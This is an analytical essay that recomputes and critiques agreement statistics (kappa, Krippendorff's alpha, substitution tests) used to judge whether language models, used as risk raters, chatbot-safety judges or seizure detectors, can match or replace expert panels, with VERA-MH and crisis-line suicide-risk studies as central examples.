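Thomas and colleagues also tried to allow for disagreement within a panel. Four counsellors from the German crisis line's suicide-prevention unit rated 100 users' chat histories on the 16 risk factors in the nurses' checklist. Five of the factors, including a suicide plan and a previous attempt, count for three points each, and the others count for one. The total places the user at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from December 2023, rated the same chats 30 times under each of nine combinations of prompt and randomness setting.

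The counsellors read the complete transcripts, while the model received, for each question, only up to five passages that a search step selected as relevant. In very-high-risk cases the median history had 303 messages from counsellors and 370 from the user, so the model may sometimes have missed a risk factor because it was not given the passage.

No items were dropped for lack of consensus. A risk factor counted as present only if at least three of the four counsellors marked it, so a two-to-two split on a suicide plan went into the reference labels as no plan. This rule resolves ties in the less cautious direction, and a tie on a triple-weighted factor could be enough to lower the risk level.

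To compare the model with the counsellors, Thomas and colleagues used what they call a regression bias-corrected alpha:

corrected alpha = observed alpha + β × (expected alpha − observed alpha)

They explain that disagreement within a group limits how well two groups can agree, and that the correction allows for this. It should therefore raise the observed value when the counsellors disagree. But they also say that the expected alpha is typically 0, which reduces the formula to (1 − β) × observed alpha. If β is between 0 and 1, the correction moves the value towards zero. For example, an observed alpha of 0.50 with a β of 0.4 becomes 0.30. Only a negative β would raise the value, but they describe β as the regression coefficient linking agreement within groups to agreement between them, and one would expect that coefficient to be positive.

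The standard correction divides the observed value by the ceiling described earlier, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With an observed value of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.87 for the four counsellors together and 0.96 for the model, the result is 0.50 / √(0.87 × 0.96) = 0.55. Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient also corrects the value upward, by making the denominator smaller.

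The published results are a further reason for doubt. The table gives them for the lowest randomness setting and two of the three prompts, one with worked examples and one without. Sensitivity is the share of chats at each level that the model also placed there, and specificity is the share of other chats that it kept out of that level. The kappas are recomputed from the published values of both, assuming 25 chats per level, as in the sampling plan.

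| Risk level | Counsellors' alpha | With examples: corrected alpha / sensitivity / kappa | Without examples: corrected alpha / sensitivity / kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.93 / 0.28 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.25 / −0.11 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.05 / −0.03 |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.06 / 0.09 |

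Without examples, the model found 6% of the 25 chats at very high risk, or about 1.5 chats, and raised no false alarms. Raw agreement is therefore 0.765, chance agreement is 0.743 and kappa is 0.09, yet the corrected alpha is 0.75. At high risk the model did no better than chance, but the corrected alpha is 0.67, which Thomas and colleagues describe as the strongest agreement at that level. Allowing for disagreement among the counsellors could not plausibly account for such large gaps between kappa and the corrected alpha.

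Thomas and colleagues suggest that the moderate agreement between the model and the counsellors may reflect a ceiling set by the counsellors' disagreement with each other. We can estimate this ceiling by treating the majority label as the mean of four ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula then raises the counsellors' reliabilities to between 0.87 and 0.98, which gives ceilings of 0.99, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.96 from low to very high risk. These are too similar to explain why the model did so badly at moderate risk. A simpler explanation is that the moderate range covers only four points, from 5 to 8, and an error in either direction can move a chat out of it, whereas a low-risk chat can leave its range only upwards.

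The results for single risk factors are also evidence against the ceiling. On social withdrawal, the counsellors' alpha was 0.92, but the model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 0.62, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The results on hopelessness do fit the idea that the model does poorly where people do, since the counsellors' alpha was 0.62 and the model's corrected alpha was between 0.24 and 0.42.

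Thomas and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.02 for the counsellors' total scores as systematic disagreement, but an error in the calculation seems more likely. The risk levels are ranges of the total, and four people who agree at 0.91 on which totals are in the lowest range, and at 0.63 or more on each of the others, can't be at chance level on the totals themselves. The validation study of the German checklist found an intraclass correlation of 0.90 for the same kind of total.

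Thomas and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that the model should not assess risk without a clinician. The sensitivities are enough to support this, without any of these alphas. Even with examples in the prompt, the model placed fewer than a third of the users at very high risk in the right category.

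## Clinicians and model judges rate suicide-risk conversations

The counsellors and the model on the German crisis line estimated how much danger each user was in, whereas evaluators of chatbots ask whether the chatbot responded safely. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians and language models grade 90 simulated conversations using a benchmark called VERA-MH. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' consensus. By the study's own counts, GPT-4o agreed with individual clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other, although the two alphas suggest that it did better. On one of the five dimensions, it missed most of the clinicians' severe grades.

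### The benchmark and its raters

In VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), one language model plays a person with a set level of suicide risk and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, grades the chatbot on five dimensions: whether it detects potential risk, asks about the risk to confirm it, guides the person to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. The grades are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm", and "not relevant", which is for conversations in which the person shows no sign of risk.

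For the validation, models playing ten invented people talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 30 conversations per chatbot. One of two psychologists and two of four counsellors or family therapists graded each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The model judges, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the same conversations.

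The clinicians and the judges answered the same narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot had named a 24-hour crisis service. One harmful behaviour is enough for a grade of "high potential for harm", so a single different answer can move a grade from best to worst. The most common disagreement between clinicians was between those two grades, in 63 of 229 cases. That is a good reason to use an alpha that counts all disagreements equally, as the main analysis did.

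Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH and employs the lead authors and all six clinicians. It also uses the benchmark to score its own AI, so it has an interest in the benchmark looking sound. But the code is public, so outsiders can repeat the exercise.

An earlier pilot, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), found much lower agreement. Its 15 clinicians, who had limited training, gave the same conversation different grades 57% of the time. The judge graded 88% of what it saw "best practice", compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never used the harshest grade, which the clinicians gave 7% of the time. Based on the published counts, the judge and a clinician gave the same grade in about 49% of comparisons. Because the judge chose "best practice" so often, much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa is below 0.15.

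The developers then broke the rubric into narrow questions and trained the raters on 40 practice conversations. Six counsellors or therapists started the training, and the four whose grades best matched a psychologist's went on to the study. The alpha of 0.77 therefore measures agreement among trained clinicians whom the researchers chose partly because they agreed with the psychologist.

Agreement also measures how consistently clinicians apply the rubric, not whether they share a view of what is safe. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a psychiatrist marked answers down for lacking an explicit AI reminder. Under VERA-MH, that psychiatrist might agree with the other clinicians, because the rubric already classes a missing reminder as suboptimal but not harmful.

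### Recomputing the coefficients

If each conversation on each dimension counts as one item, there are 450 items. The three clinicians were unanimous on 336, split two to one on 113 and gave three different grades on one. Each item has three pairs of clinicians, of which two disagree in a two-to-one split and all three disagree in a three-way split. So 113 × 2 + 3 = 229 of the 1,350 pairs disagreed, and observed agreement is 0.830. Bentley and colleagues write that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, which is the share of items without a unanimous grade, while 17% of pairs disagreed.

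The clinicians gave "suboptimal" 454 times, "best practice" 414 times, "high potential for harm" 322 times and "not relevant" 160 times. The squares of each rating's share of the total add up to a chance agreement of 0.278. The coefficient is (0.830 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278) = 0.765, which matches the published 0.77.

GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, so its observed agreement is 0.828. It used the same four grades 162, 125, 98 and 65 times, so chance agreement, calculated as in Cohen's kappa, is 0.275. From these we can calculate three figures that the study doesn't report:

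- pairwise kappa: (0.828 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) = 0.76
- Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient: (0.828 − 0.275) / (0.915 − 0.275) = 0.86
- Williams' index: 0.828 / 0.830 = 1.00

The highest agreement that one grade per item could reach with this panel is (336 + 113 × 2/3 + 1/3) / 450 = 0.915.

| Comparison | Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | alpha 0.77 | How consistently do these clinicians apply the rubric? |
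| GPT-4o with individual clinicians | kappa 0.76 (recomputed) | How well does the judge agree with one clinician? |
| The same, relative to the clinicians' own agreement | Williams' index 1.00 (recomputed) | Does it agree with them as often as they agree with each other? |
| The same, relative to the attainable maximum | Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient 0.86 (recomputed) | How close does it come to the best possible set of single grades? |
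| GPT-4o with the consensus | alpha 0.81 | How well does it reproduce the majority's grade? |
| GPT-4o and the clinicians as one panel | alpha 0.76 | How consistent is a panel that includes the judge? |
| Clinicians with the consensus | kappa 0.88 (recomputed) | How often do clinicians side with their own majority? |

On average, GPT-4o grades like one of these clinicians, as the comparison between 0.76 and 0.77 shows. The 0.86 is higher only because its denominator is smaller, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o does better than that.

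### Why 0.81 should not be set beside 0.77

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the benchmark. The paper cites agreement of 0.77 between clinicians, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and judges, to justify using a model as the judge. The second figure comes from comparing judges with the clinicians' consensus, which, like an average, is easier to match than an individual clinician. For example, the same GPT-4o grades have a kappa of 0.76 with individual clinicians and an alpha of 0.81 with the consensus.

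We can also score the clinicians against the consensus. All three match it on the 336 unanimous items, and two match it on each of the 113 items split two to one. On the one item where all three disagreed, the researchers used the psychologist's grade as the consensus, so only the psychologist matches. That makes 1,008 + 226 + 1 = 1,235 matches out of 1,350, or 91.5%, and a kappa of about 0.88. The judge's kappa is 0.81, so it does worse than the clinicians by this measure.

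But this comparison favors the clinicians over the judge, because each clinician cast one of the three votes that formed the consensus. Whenever the panel splits two to one, two clinicians match the consensus by definition.

A fairer benchmark would be a fourth clinician who had no vote. The study didn't have one, but its counts limit how well such a clinician could do. Suppose that each item has only two plausible grades, and consider two extremes:

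- All the disagreement comes from items that divide the profession evenly, and everyone agrees on the rest. The fourth clinician would then match the majority no more often than an individual, on 83% of items, for a kappa of 0.77.
- Every item is equally disputed, with about 9% of clinicians departing from the usual grade. The majority would settle on the usual grade for about 98% of items, and the fourth clinician would match the majority on 89%, for a kappa of 0.84.

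The four judges' alphas against the consensus, from 0.77 to 0.82, all fall within this range. So we can't tell from the consensus figures whether any judge is better or worse than a clinician from outside the panel. With a larger panel, each member's own vote would matter less, but we would still need an outside clinician.

### The psychologist was rarely outvoted

The three clinicians were not interchangeable, although comparing GPT-4o with the average clinician assumes that they were. When the panel split two to one, the other two outvoted the psychologist in only 7 of 113 cases. If the raters were interchangeable, we would expect about 38.

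The psychologist's grade matched another clinician's in 778 of 900 comparisons, or 86%. The other two clinicians agreed with each other on 343 of 450 items, or 76%. If all three used the four grades about equally often, the kappas are roughly 0.81 and 0.67.

GPT-4o's alpha with the psychologist is 0.80, which corresponds to the same grade on about 385 of 450 items. GPT-4o matched individual clinicians 1,118 times in total, so about 733 matches were with the counsellors and therapists. That is 81% of the 900 comparisons with them, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

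The judge therefore agrees with a counsellor or therapist less often than a psychologist does, but more often than another counsellor or therapist does. Replacing a counsellor with GPT-4o would slightly raise the panel's agreement, while replacing the psychologist would lower it. These results are weak evidence of who grades best, because the training used a psychologist's grades as the standard. A counsellor who departs from those grades may be making a mistake or may have a reasonable objection to the rubric.

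### Adding the judge as a fourth rater

When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, alpha fell by 0.01, to 0.76. They call the difference negligible. As with the combined ICC, how reassuring this is depends on the size of the panel.

With *R* experts and one model there are *R*(*R* + 1)/2 pairs of raters per item, and the model is in *R* of them. Its share of the pairs is therefore 2/(*R* + 1), which is half with three experts and an eighth with fifteen. If the model uses the grades about as often as the experts do, then approximately

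combined alpha = (1 − share) × experts' alpha + share × model's kappa with individual experts

For GPT-4o this gives 0.5 × 0.765 + 0.5 × 0.763 = 0.764, in line with the published 0.76.

Bentley and colleagues treat an alpha of at least 0.70 as reliable. With their three clinicians, the combined alpha would reach that level if a judge had a kappa of only about 0.64 with individual clinicians. With fifteen clinicians who agreed equally well, a kappa of about 0.24 would be enough.

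A judge that graded everything "suboptimal" would have a kappa of zero with every clinician. It would lower the combined alpha from 0.77 to 0.36 in a panel of three, but only to 0.68 in a panel of fifteen.

### Sensitivity to the severe grade

Someone choosing a judge for a safety benchmark mainly needs to know whether it detects harmful behaviour. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" on 106 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same grade to 82 of them (77%) and GPT-5.2 to 90 (85%), with the other two judges in between, so each judge missed 16 to 24 of these items. Alpha gives such a miss no more weight than a confusion between "best practice" and "suboptimal". The best and worst judges differ by only eight items, which could easily be chance.

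Compared with individual clinicians, GPT-4o underestimated the harm 61 times, giving "best practice" or "suboptimal" where the clinician gave "high potential for harm". It made the opposite error 53 times. These counts leave out every comparison in which GPT-4o or the clinician chose "not relevant", so they don't show whether its errors are balanced overall.

We can work out how much that omission matters:

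- The clinicians gave the severe grade 322 times. Subtracting the 61 underestimates leaves 261 comparisons in which GPT-4o either gave the severe grade too or chose "not relevant".
- GPT-4o gave the severe grade to 98 items, which makes 294 comparisons with clinicians. Subtracting the 53 overestimates leaves 241 in which the clinician either gave the severe grade too or chose "not relevant".

GPT-4o and the clinicians can therefore have agreed on the severe grade at most 241 times. In at least 20 comparisons, GPT-4o must have rated a conversation as having no relevant risk when a clinician rated it as having a high potential for harm. These are also misses, and arguably worse than those where GPT-4o rated the behaviour suboptimal.

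When a clinician gave the severe grade, GPT-4o agreed at most 75% of the time, while a second clinician would have agreed between 74% and 90% of the time. The second range comes from the 322 severe grades, which appear in 644 comparisons with another clinician. Between 63 and 165 of these comparisons were disagreements, since no other type of disagreement was more common than the 51 between "best practice" and "suboptimal". GPT-4o was probably less sensitive to harm than a fellow clinician, although its overall agreement was the same.

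Using several judges together, as Bentley and colleagues suggest, will help only if the judges make different errors. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other at 0.87, more than either agreed with the consensus (0.81 and 0.82), so they probably share some of their errors. Running one judge repeatedly would help even less. Five runs of the same judge agreed at 0.92 to 0.98, so an error in one run will usually recur in the next.

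Misses and false alarms partly cancel out when the benchmark adds up grades. GPT-4o gave the severe grade to 22% of all items, close to the consensus figure of 24%. That may be good enough for comparing chatbots' totals.

### Differences between dimensions and chatbots

The errors cancel less within a single dimension. The table's percentages of severe grades are recomputed from the reasons the clinicians and GPT-4o gave for those grades. The last column counts the conversations that GPT-4o graded more harshly or more mildly than the consensus, excluding any that GPT-4o or the consensus rated "not relevant".

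| Dimension | Alpha: clinicians | Alpha: GPT-4o and consensus | Severe grades: clinicians / GPT-4o | GPT-4o harsher / milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1% / 0% | 1 / 1 |
| Confirms risk | 0.73 | 0.75 | 54% / 50% | 5 / 8 |
| Guides to human care | 0.63 | 0.69 | 50% / 56% | 10 / 4 |
| Supportive conversation | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 0.74 | 0.56 | 14% / 3% | 9 / 12 |

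The clinicians gave 37 severe grades out of 270 on AI boundaries, 27 because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a specific condition and 10 because it had shared information about possible suicide methods. GPT-4o gave the severe grade to only three of the 90 conversations. Each conversation had three clinician grades, so GPT-4o matched at most 9 of the 37 severe grades and missed at least 28, or about three quarters.

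GPT-4o's leniency on boundaries doesn't show in the overall figures because it graded more severely than the clinicians on guiding people to human care. But VERA-MH reports each dimension separately, so the two errors don't cancel in the results a developer reads. With GPT-4o as the judge, a chatbot that diagnoses its users could look much safer on boundaries than clinicians would consider it. Sonnet 4.5 was also milder than the consensus on boundaries, while GPT-5.2 was more often harsher.

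The clinicians' alphas on the five dimensions average 0.62, and all are lower than their overall alpha of 0.77, because pooling the dimensions raises alpha, as pooling the factors did for the psychiatrists. The low alpha for supportive conversation partly reflects the prevalence effect, since the grades on that dimension were very unevenly distributed.

The five dimensions aren't independent. A rater who sees no sign of risk, and no false alarm by the chatbot, rates all five "not relevant", so one disagreement about whether the user shows signs of risk can count as five disagreements about the chatbot. The consensus was "not relevant" on 64 items, but the clinicians gave that rating only 160 times, so they can't have been unanimous on many more than half of the 64. Bentley and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four dependent dimensions for these conversations, and the clinicians'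 alpha barely changed.

GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus also depended on which chatbot it was grading. Its alpha was 0.92 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.96) for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 (0.59 to 0.81) for those with Gemini 3, and the intervals don't overlap. GPT-4o's answers were probably easier to grade, since the clinicians also agreed with each other most about them and the other judges showed a similar pattern. The gap is therefore probably not due to GPT-4o being better at grading itself. In practice rounds, the clinicians had been less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer answers with more parts.

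This matters because developers will mostly run the benchmark on new chatbots. Belli and colleagues' 2026 results cover Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, with 100 invented people instead of ten and up to 30 turns per conversation instead of 20. If newer chatbots' answers are as hard to grade as Gemini 3's, the judge's agreement with clinicians will be closer to 0.71 than to 0.81.

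## Seizure detectors against expert readers: could a model replace a panel member?

Bentley and colleagues added a model judge to their panel as an extra rater. To save experts' time, though, the model has to replace a panel member, so it matters whether agreement falls when it does. Researchers who develop seizure detectors for newborns have tested this in several ways, and the same detector can pass one test and fail another.

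Seizures in newborns often cause no visible signs, so clinicians look for them in an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Experts don't always agree on which stretches show a seizure. Seizures are also rare, and one dataset from Cork contains about fifty times as much seizure-free time as seizure time. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) compared nine tests of whether a detector reads these recordings as well as an expert.

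### Nine tests of expert equivalence

Five of the tests replace each expert in turn with the detector and recalculate the panel's agreement, four with Fleiss' kappa and one with Gwet's AC1. The detector passes if agreement doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Depending on the version, this has to hold for the average substitution, most substitutions, every substitution or at least one.

Two tests compare the experts' agreement with each other to the detector's agreement with their majority. The detector passes if the two 95% intervals overlap or if its interval is higher. The other two tests treat each expert in turn as the reference and score the detector and the other experts against that person. The detector passes if it trails the other experts by no more than they trail each other.

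A substitution, like an added judge, moves the panel's agreement less the larger the panel is. Each member of a panel of *k* experts is in a share 2/*k* of the pairs, so if the detector marks about as much seizure as the experts do, then approximately

average change in kappa = (2/*k*) × (detector's kappa with individual experts − experts' kappa with each other)

If a detector's kappa with the experts is 0.12 lower than their kappa with each other, replacing one expert with the detector lowers agreement by 0.08 on a three-member panel but by only 0.008 on a thirty-member panel. Omar and colleagues therefore reduce the drop that AltRA-Test permits as the panel grows.

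### Which tests let poor readers pass

Kljajic and colleagues simulated panels of 30 readers, with a known right answer, to see which tests can distinguish good readers from bad ones. Between 1 and 29 of the readers followed the right answer closely. The others marked too much or too little seizure, or made errors in no consistent direction. The researchers then tested each reader against the other 29, as if that reader were the detector.

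A good test passes the accurate readers and fails the rest. The table gives the share of readers that each test classified correctly, with more weight on panels that had more accurate readers. A test that passed every reader would score 0.656. The ratios compare seizure-free time with seizure time.

| Test | Poor readers mark too much or too little: 1:1 / 25:1 | Poor readers err in no consistent direction: 1:1 / 25:1 |
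|---|---|---|
| Substitution, average change in kappa | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.991 / 0.987 |
| Substitution, average change in AC1 | 0.993 / 0.848 | 0.991 / 0.802 |
| Substitution, most experts | 0.882 / 0.926 | 0.849 / 0.853 |
| Substitution, every expert | 0.746 / 0.817 | 0.765 / 0.731 |
| Substitution, any one expert | 0.662 / 0.658 | 0.658 / 0.658 |
| Agreement with the majority, kappa | 0.884 / 0.842 | 0.854 / 0.854 |
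| Agreement with the majority, AC1 | 0.872 / 0.847 | 0.854 / 0.854 |
| Each expert as reference (both versions) | 0.660 / 0.690 | 0.660 / 0.658 |

The "any one expert" test and the two that use each expert as the reference let nearly every poor reader pass. A panel of 29 almost always includes someone whom a poor reader can replace without loss. The reference tests take their margin from the widest gap between any two panel members, and 29 readers allow almost 11,000 such comparisons, so the worst member determines the margin. The test that required success against every expert failed all the poor readers, but also too many of the accurate ones.

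The AC1 version was as good as the kappa version when the classes were balanced, but much worse when non-seizure outnumbered seizure 25 to 1. At that ratio, a reader who marks the right amount of seizure but always in the wrong places has an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of −0.04 with an accurate reader.

The average change in kappa did best, which supports using it, with two reservations. The simulated readers err independently from one moment to the next, whereas real experts may all misread the same ambiguous stretch of the recording. One of the researchers, Robert Hogan, had used this test in an earlier paper claiming expert-level detection, so the comparison favours his own earlier choice, though the code is public and others can check it.

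No substitution test can make up for a badly chosen panel, because even the best one measures a reader against that panel. When most of the panel were poor readers, more poor readers passed.

### A published detector on real recordings

Kljajic and colleagues also tested a 2019 detector, the only one for newborns they could find with public code. They used recordings of 79 babies from Helsinki, on which three experts had reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77. The detector failed because the 5th percentile of the average change in kappa was −0.176, below the allowed −0.077. It also failed the other three kappa substitution tests, including one that nearly every simulated reader had passed.

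The detector did pass the kappa test against the experts' majority. Its kappa with the reference annotations was about 0.70, calculated from the published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, which is close enough to 0.77 for the two intervals to overlap. But, as with VERA-MH's judges, a majority is easier to match than an individual, so a detector as good as the experts should score above 0.77. An earlier validation study had called the detector non-inferior to experts using yet another criterion.

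### No significant difference is not equivalence

In an earlier version of the substitution test, a detector passed if the 95% interval for the change in kappa included zero for at least one expert. This rule favored detectors tested in small studies, because less precise estimates have wider intervals, which are more likely to include zero. Suppose a study estimates that a detector lowers kappa by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06. The interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.02, so the detector passes. With four times as many babies and the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.03 and the interval −0.16 to −0.04, so the detector would fail.

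An interval that includes zero means only that the data are compatible with no change. In the smaller study, they are equally compatible with a drop of 0.20. A claim of equivalence or non-inferiority needs a limit on the acceptable drop and enough data to rule out a larger one. A model that fails such a test may still be no worse than the experts, because the study may have been too small to show it.

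Kljajic and colleagues' version does set a limit, but they derive it from the uncertainty in the experts' own kappa, which is also larger in smaller studies. The Helsinki margin of 0.077 implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the experts' kappa. If the standard error of the change were 0.03, a detector could pass with an average drop of up to 0.028. With a quarter as many babies, both standard errors would double, and a detector could pass with an average drop of up to 0.055.

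AltRA-Test ties the margin to the experts' disagreement instead. With three raters, the substitution is allowed to increase disagreement by a tenth, so agreement among the Helsinki experts could drop by 0.1 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.023. The tenth is still a convention, but the margin does not widen when a study includes fewer babies.

### The alternative annotator test

The same research group's earlier test compares the model with one person at a time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three annotators and suggest 50 to 100 items. The procedure is:

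1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same grade as the model, and the share who gave the same grade as the person left out. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores.)
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
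4. Subtract a cost allowance from the person's proportion, because people are slower and more expensive. The model wins if its own proportion is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators the model beats. The model passes if it is at least 0.5.

Six answers are too few for a real test, but the invented table shows how the counting works. If we leave out E, the strict clinician, the model does at least as well as E on all six answers, and E does at least as well as the model on two. If we leave out A, the model and A tie on every answer, because they gave the same grade on five and each matched one other clinician on the sixth. Both proportions are then 1, so the model can beat A only because of the allowance.

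Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost the most. Ties cancel out, so with enough items a model can beat an expert even if the model is closer to the panel on only 10% of items and the expert is closer on 25%. An expert's hourly rate doesn't affect how much harm a missed danger does, so a safety evaluation should probably use a smaller allowance.

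Three of their ten datasets have expert labels. They tested six models from 2024, at first without examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Experts | Experts' agreement | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTeen: emotional support that chatbots give queer young people | 4 | Fleiss' kappa 0.53 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
| MT-Bench: which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 | none |
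| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 | average correlation 0.74 | none |

The overall pass on LGBTeen hides large differences between the ten aspects the experts graded. All the models did well on sensitivity, but only one or two passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. A developer who relied on the overall result would use the model for judgements on which it had failed.

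On SummEval, two models passed in repeated samples of 100 items once the prompt included four worked examples. With the examples, the models used the scale more like the experts did, so some of the earlier failures probably came from rating too strictly or leniently rather than from an inability to judge summaries. Newer models need less help. When Omar and colleagues replaced one rating per summary with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

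The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items, but its winning rate was zero. Ties inflate the 77%, and the test had little power because each expert had graded only about 82 items. With an allowance of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best model apparently failed on all three expert datasets, however many items the researchers used.

### Agreement relative to the experts' own

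A simpler measure divides the model's agreement with the experts by the experts' agreement with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) applied it to diagnosis in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*. Seven resident physicians and several language models read 360 text-chat consultations and listed three possible diagnoses for each.

The average version of the ratio works like Williams' index, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched or exceeded the physicians' own consistency.

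The "optimistic" version divides the model's highest agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between any two physicians. Kopanichuk and colleagues take a value above 1 to mean that a model deserves to join the panel, since at least one physician is further from the average physician than the model is. The formula doesn't support this, because it uses the model's best match and not its average. If pairs of physicians agree on 50% to 80% of cases, averaging 65%, and a model agrees with individual physicians on 30% to 55%, averaging 42%, the optimistic ratio is 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1, while the average ratio is 0.42 / 0.65 ≈ 0.65. Only a ratio below 1 is informative, and two of the models fell below 1 on one of the optimistic measures.

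Neither version corrects for chance, so a model that always lists common illnesses has an advantage. In half of the consultations, an expert who knew the illness played the patient from a script. These cases had a right answer, but the ratio doesn't use it. If the physicians tend to miss the same illness, a model that also misses it will score well.

### A second panel that regrades the same cases

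VERA-MH's validation had no clinician from outside the panel to compare with the judge. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) recruited such clinicians for *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. At a public hospital in South Africa, panels of two specialists reviewed 300 patient records and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then graded one model's diagnosis for each patient from 1 to 5 on four scales. A jury of three other models graded the same 300 diagnoses, and a second human panel regraded 30 of them.

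| Scale | Rank correlation with first panel: jury / second panel | Weighted kappa with first panel: jury / second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses considered | 0.52 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.32 |

The jury agreed with the first panel more closely than the second panel did on every scale. Its advantage is clear in the rank correlations but very small in kappa for diagnosis and safety. The jury graded about one point more strictly than the first panel, which lowers kappa but doesn't affect a rank correlation. Bassett and colleagues later removed that difference by fitting the jury's scores to the panel's.

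The second panel's figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 cases. A rough 95% interval for its correlation on safety runs from −0.08 to 0.59, which includes the jury's 0.52. The jury also had the advantage of averaging three models' scores. A fairer comparison would use the same 30 cases for both.

The second panel saw only the first panel's conclusions and the model's output, not the patient records. The jury saw close to the same material, so the second panel is a reasonable basis for comparison with the jury. But this doesn't show how well two panels would agree if both had read the records, which would be more useful to a developer who wants to know how much of a model's disagreement with a panel is ordinary disagreement between specialists.

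The first panel is not always right either. Senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models and the first panels had disagreed most about the diagnosis, and Bassett and colleagues report that the results favoured the models.

### The advantage of never dissenting

Suppose there are two grades, and on every item 60% of experts choose one and 40% choose the other. Two randomly chosen experts agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's grade agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, which is more often than the experts agree with each other.

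If the majority's share is *p*, the model's advantage is

*p* − (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*)

The advantage is zero when the experts are unanimous or evenly split, and largest when they split 75 to 25. At that split, the model agrees with individual experts 75% of the time, and they agree with each other 62.5% of the time. We should therefore expect a ratio above 1, or a rise in agreement after a substitution, from a model that has learned the usual answer, even if it has learned nothing that the experts don't know.

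Calderon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own test, that the best possible judge always gives the panel's most common grade. If *c* panel members, including the expert, chose an expert's grade, that expert matches *c* − 1 of the others. A model that gives a different grade that is at least as common matches at least *c* of them. If the model gives the same grade as the expert, they tie. A model that always gives the most common grade therefore never does worse than the person it would replace.

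The number of experts such a model beats depends on who dissents. If each expert joins the minority on a different 40% of items, the model beats them all. If the same 60% of the profession always takes one side, the model ties with them and beats only the other 40%. The average agreement among experts is 52% in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the model has outperformed the whole profession or only matched the majority.

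The cost allowance makes a pass mean even less when experts disagree this much. Suppose a large panel splits 60 to 40 on every item, and a model chooses its ratings by coin toss. The model is closer to the panel than an individual expert is on 20% of items and further away on 30%. This gap of 10 percentage points is within the allowance of 20, so the model passes with enough items. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators can let a model pass, and recommend a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random model passed AltRA-Test only when the raters' alpha was below about 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

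### When a dissenting expert matters

Following the majority is a good thing when raters dissent by mistake. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets contains photographs whose correct labels are known, and people label them correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed AltRA-Test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. On a task like this, a model that passes is as accurate as a typical rater.

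Safety concerns are different if only a few experts know enough to notice them. Suppose one clinician in five would recognise a dangerous drug interaction in certain chatbot answers, and the other four would call those answers safe. A panel of three has a 49% chance of including someone who flags such an answer. If a model that follows the majority replaces one of them, the chance falls to 36%. Yet average agreement on these answers rises from 68% to 76%, so a substitution test would count the change as an improvement.

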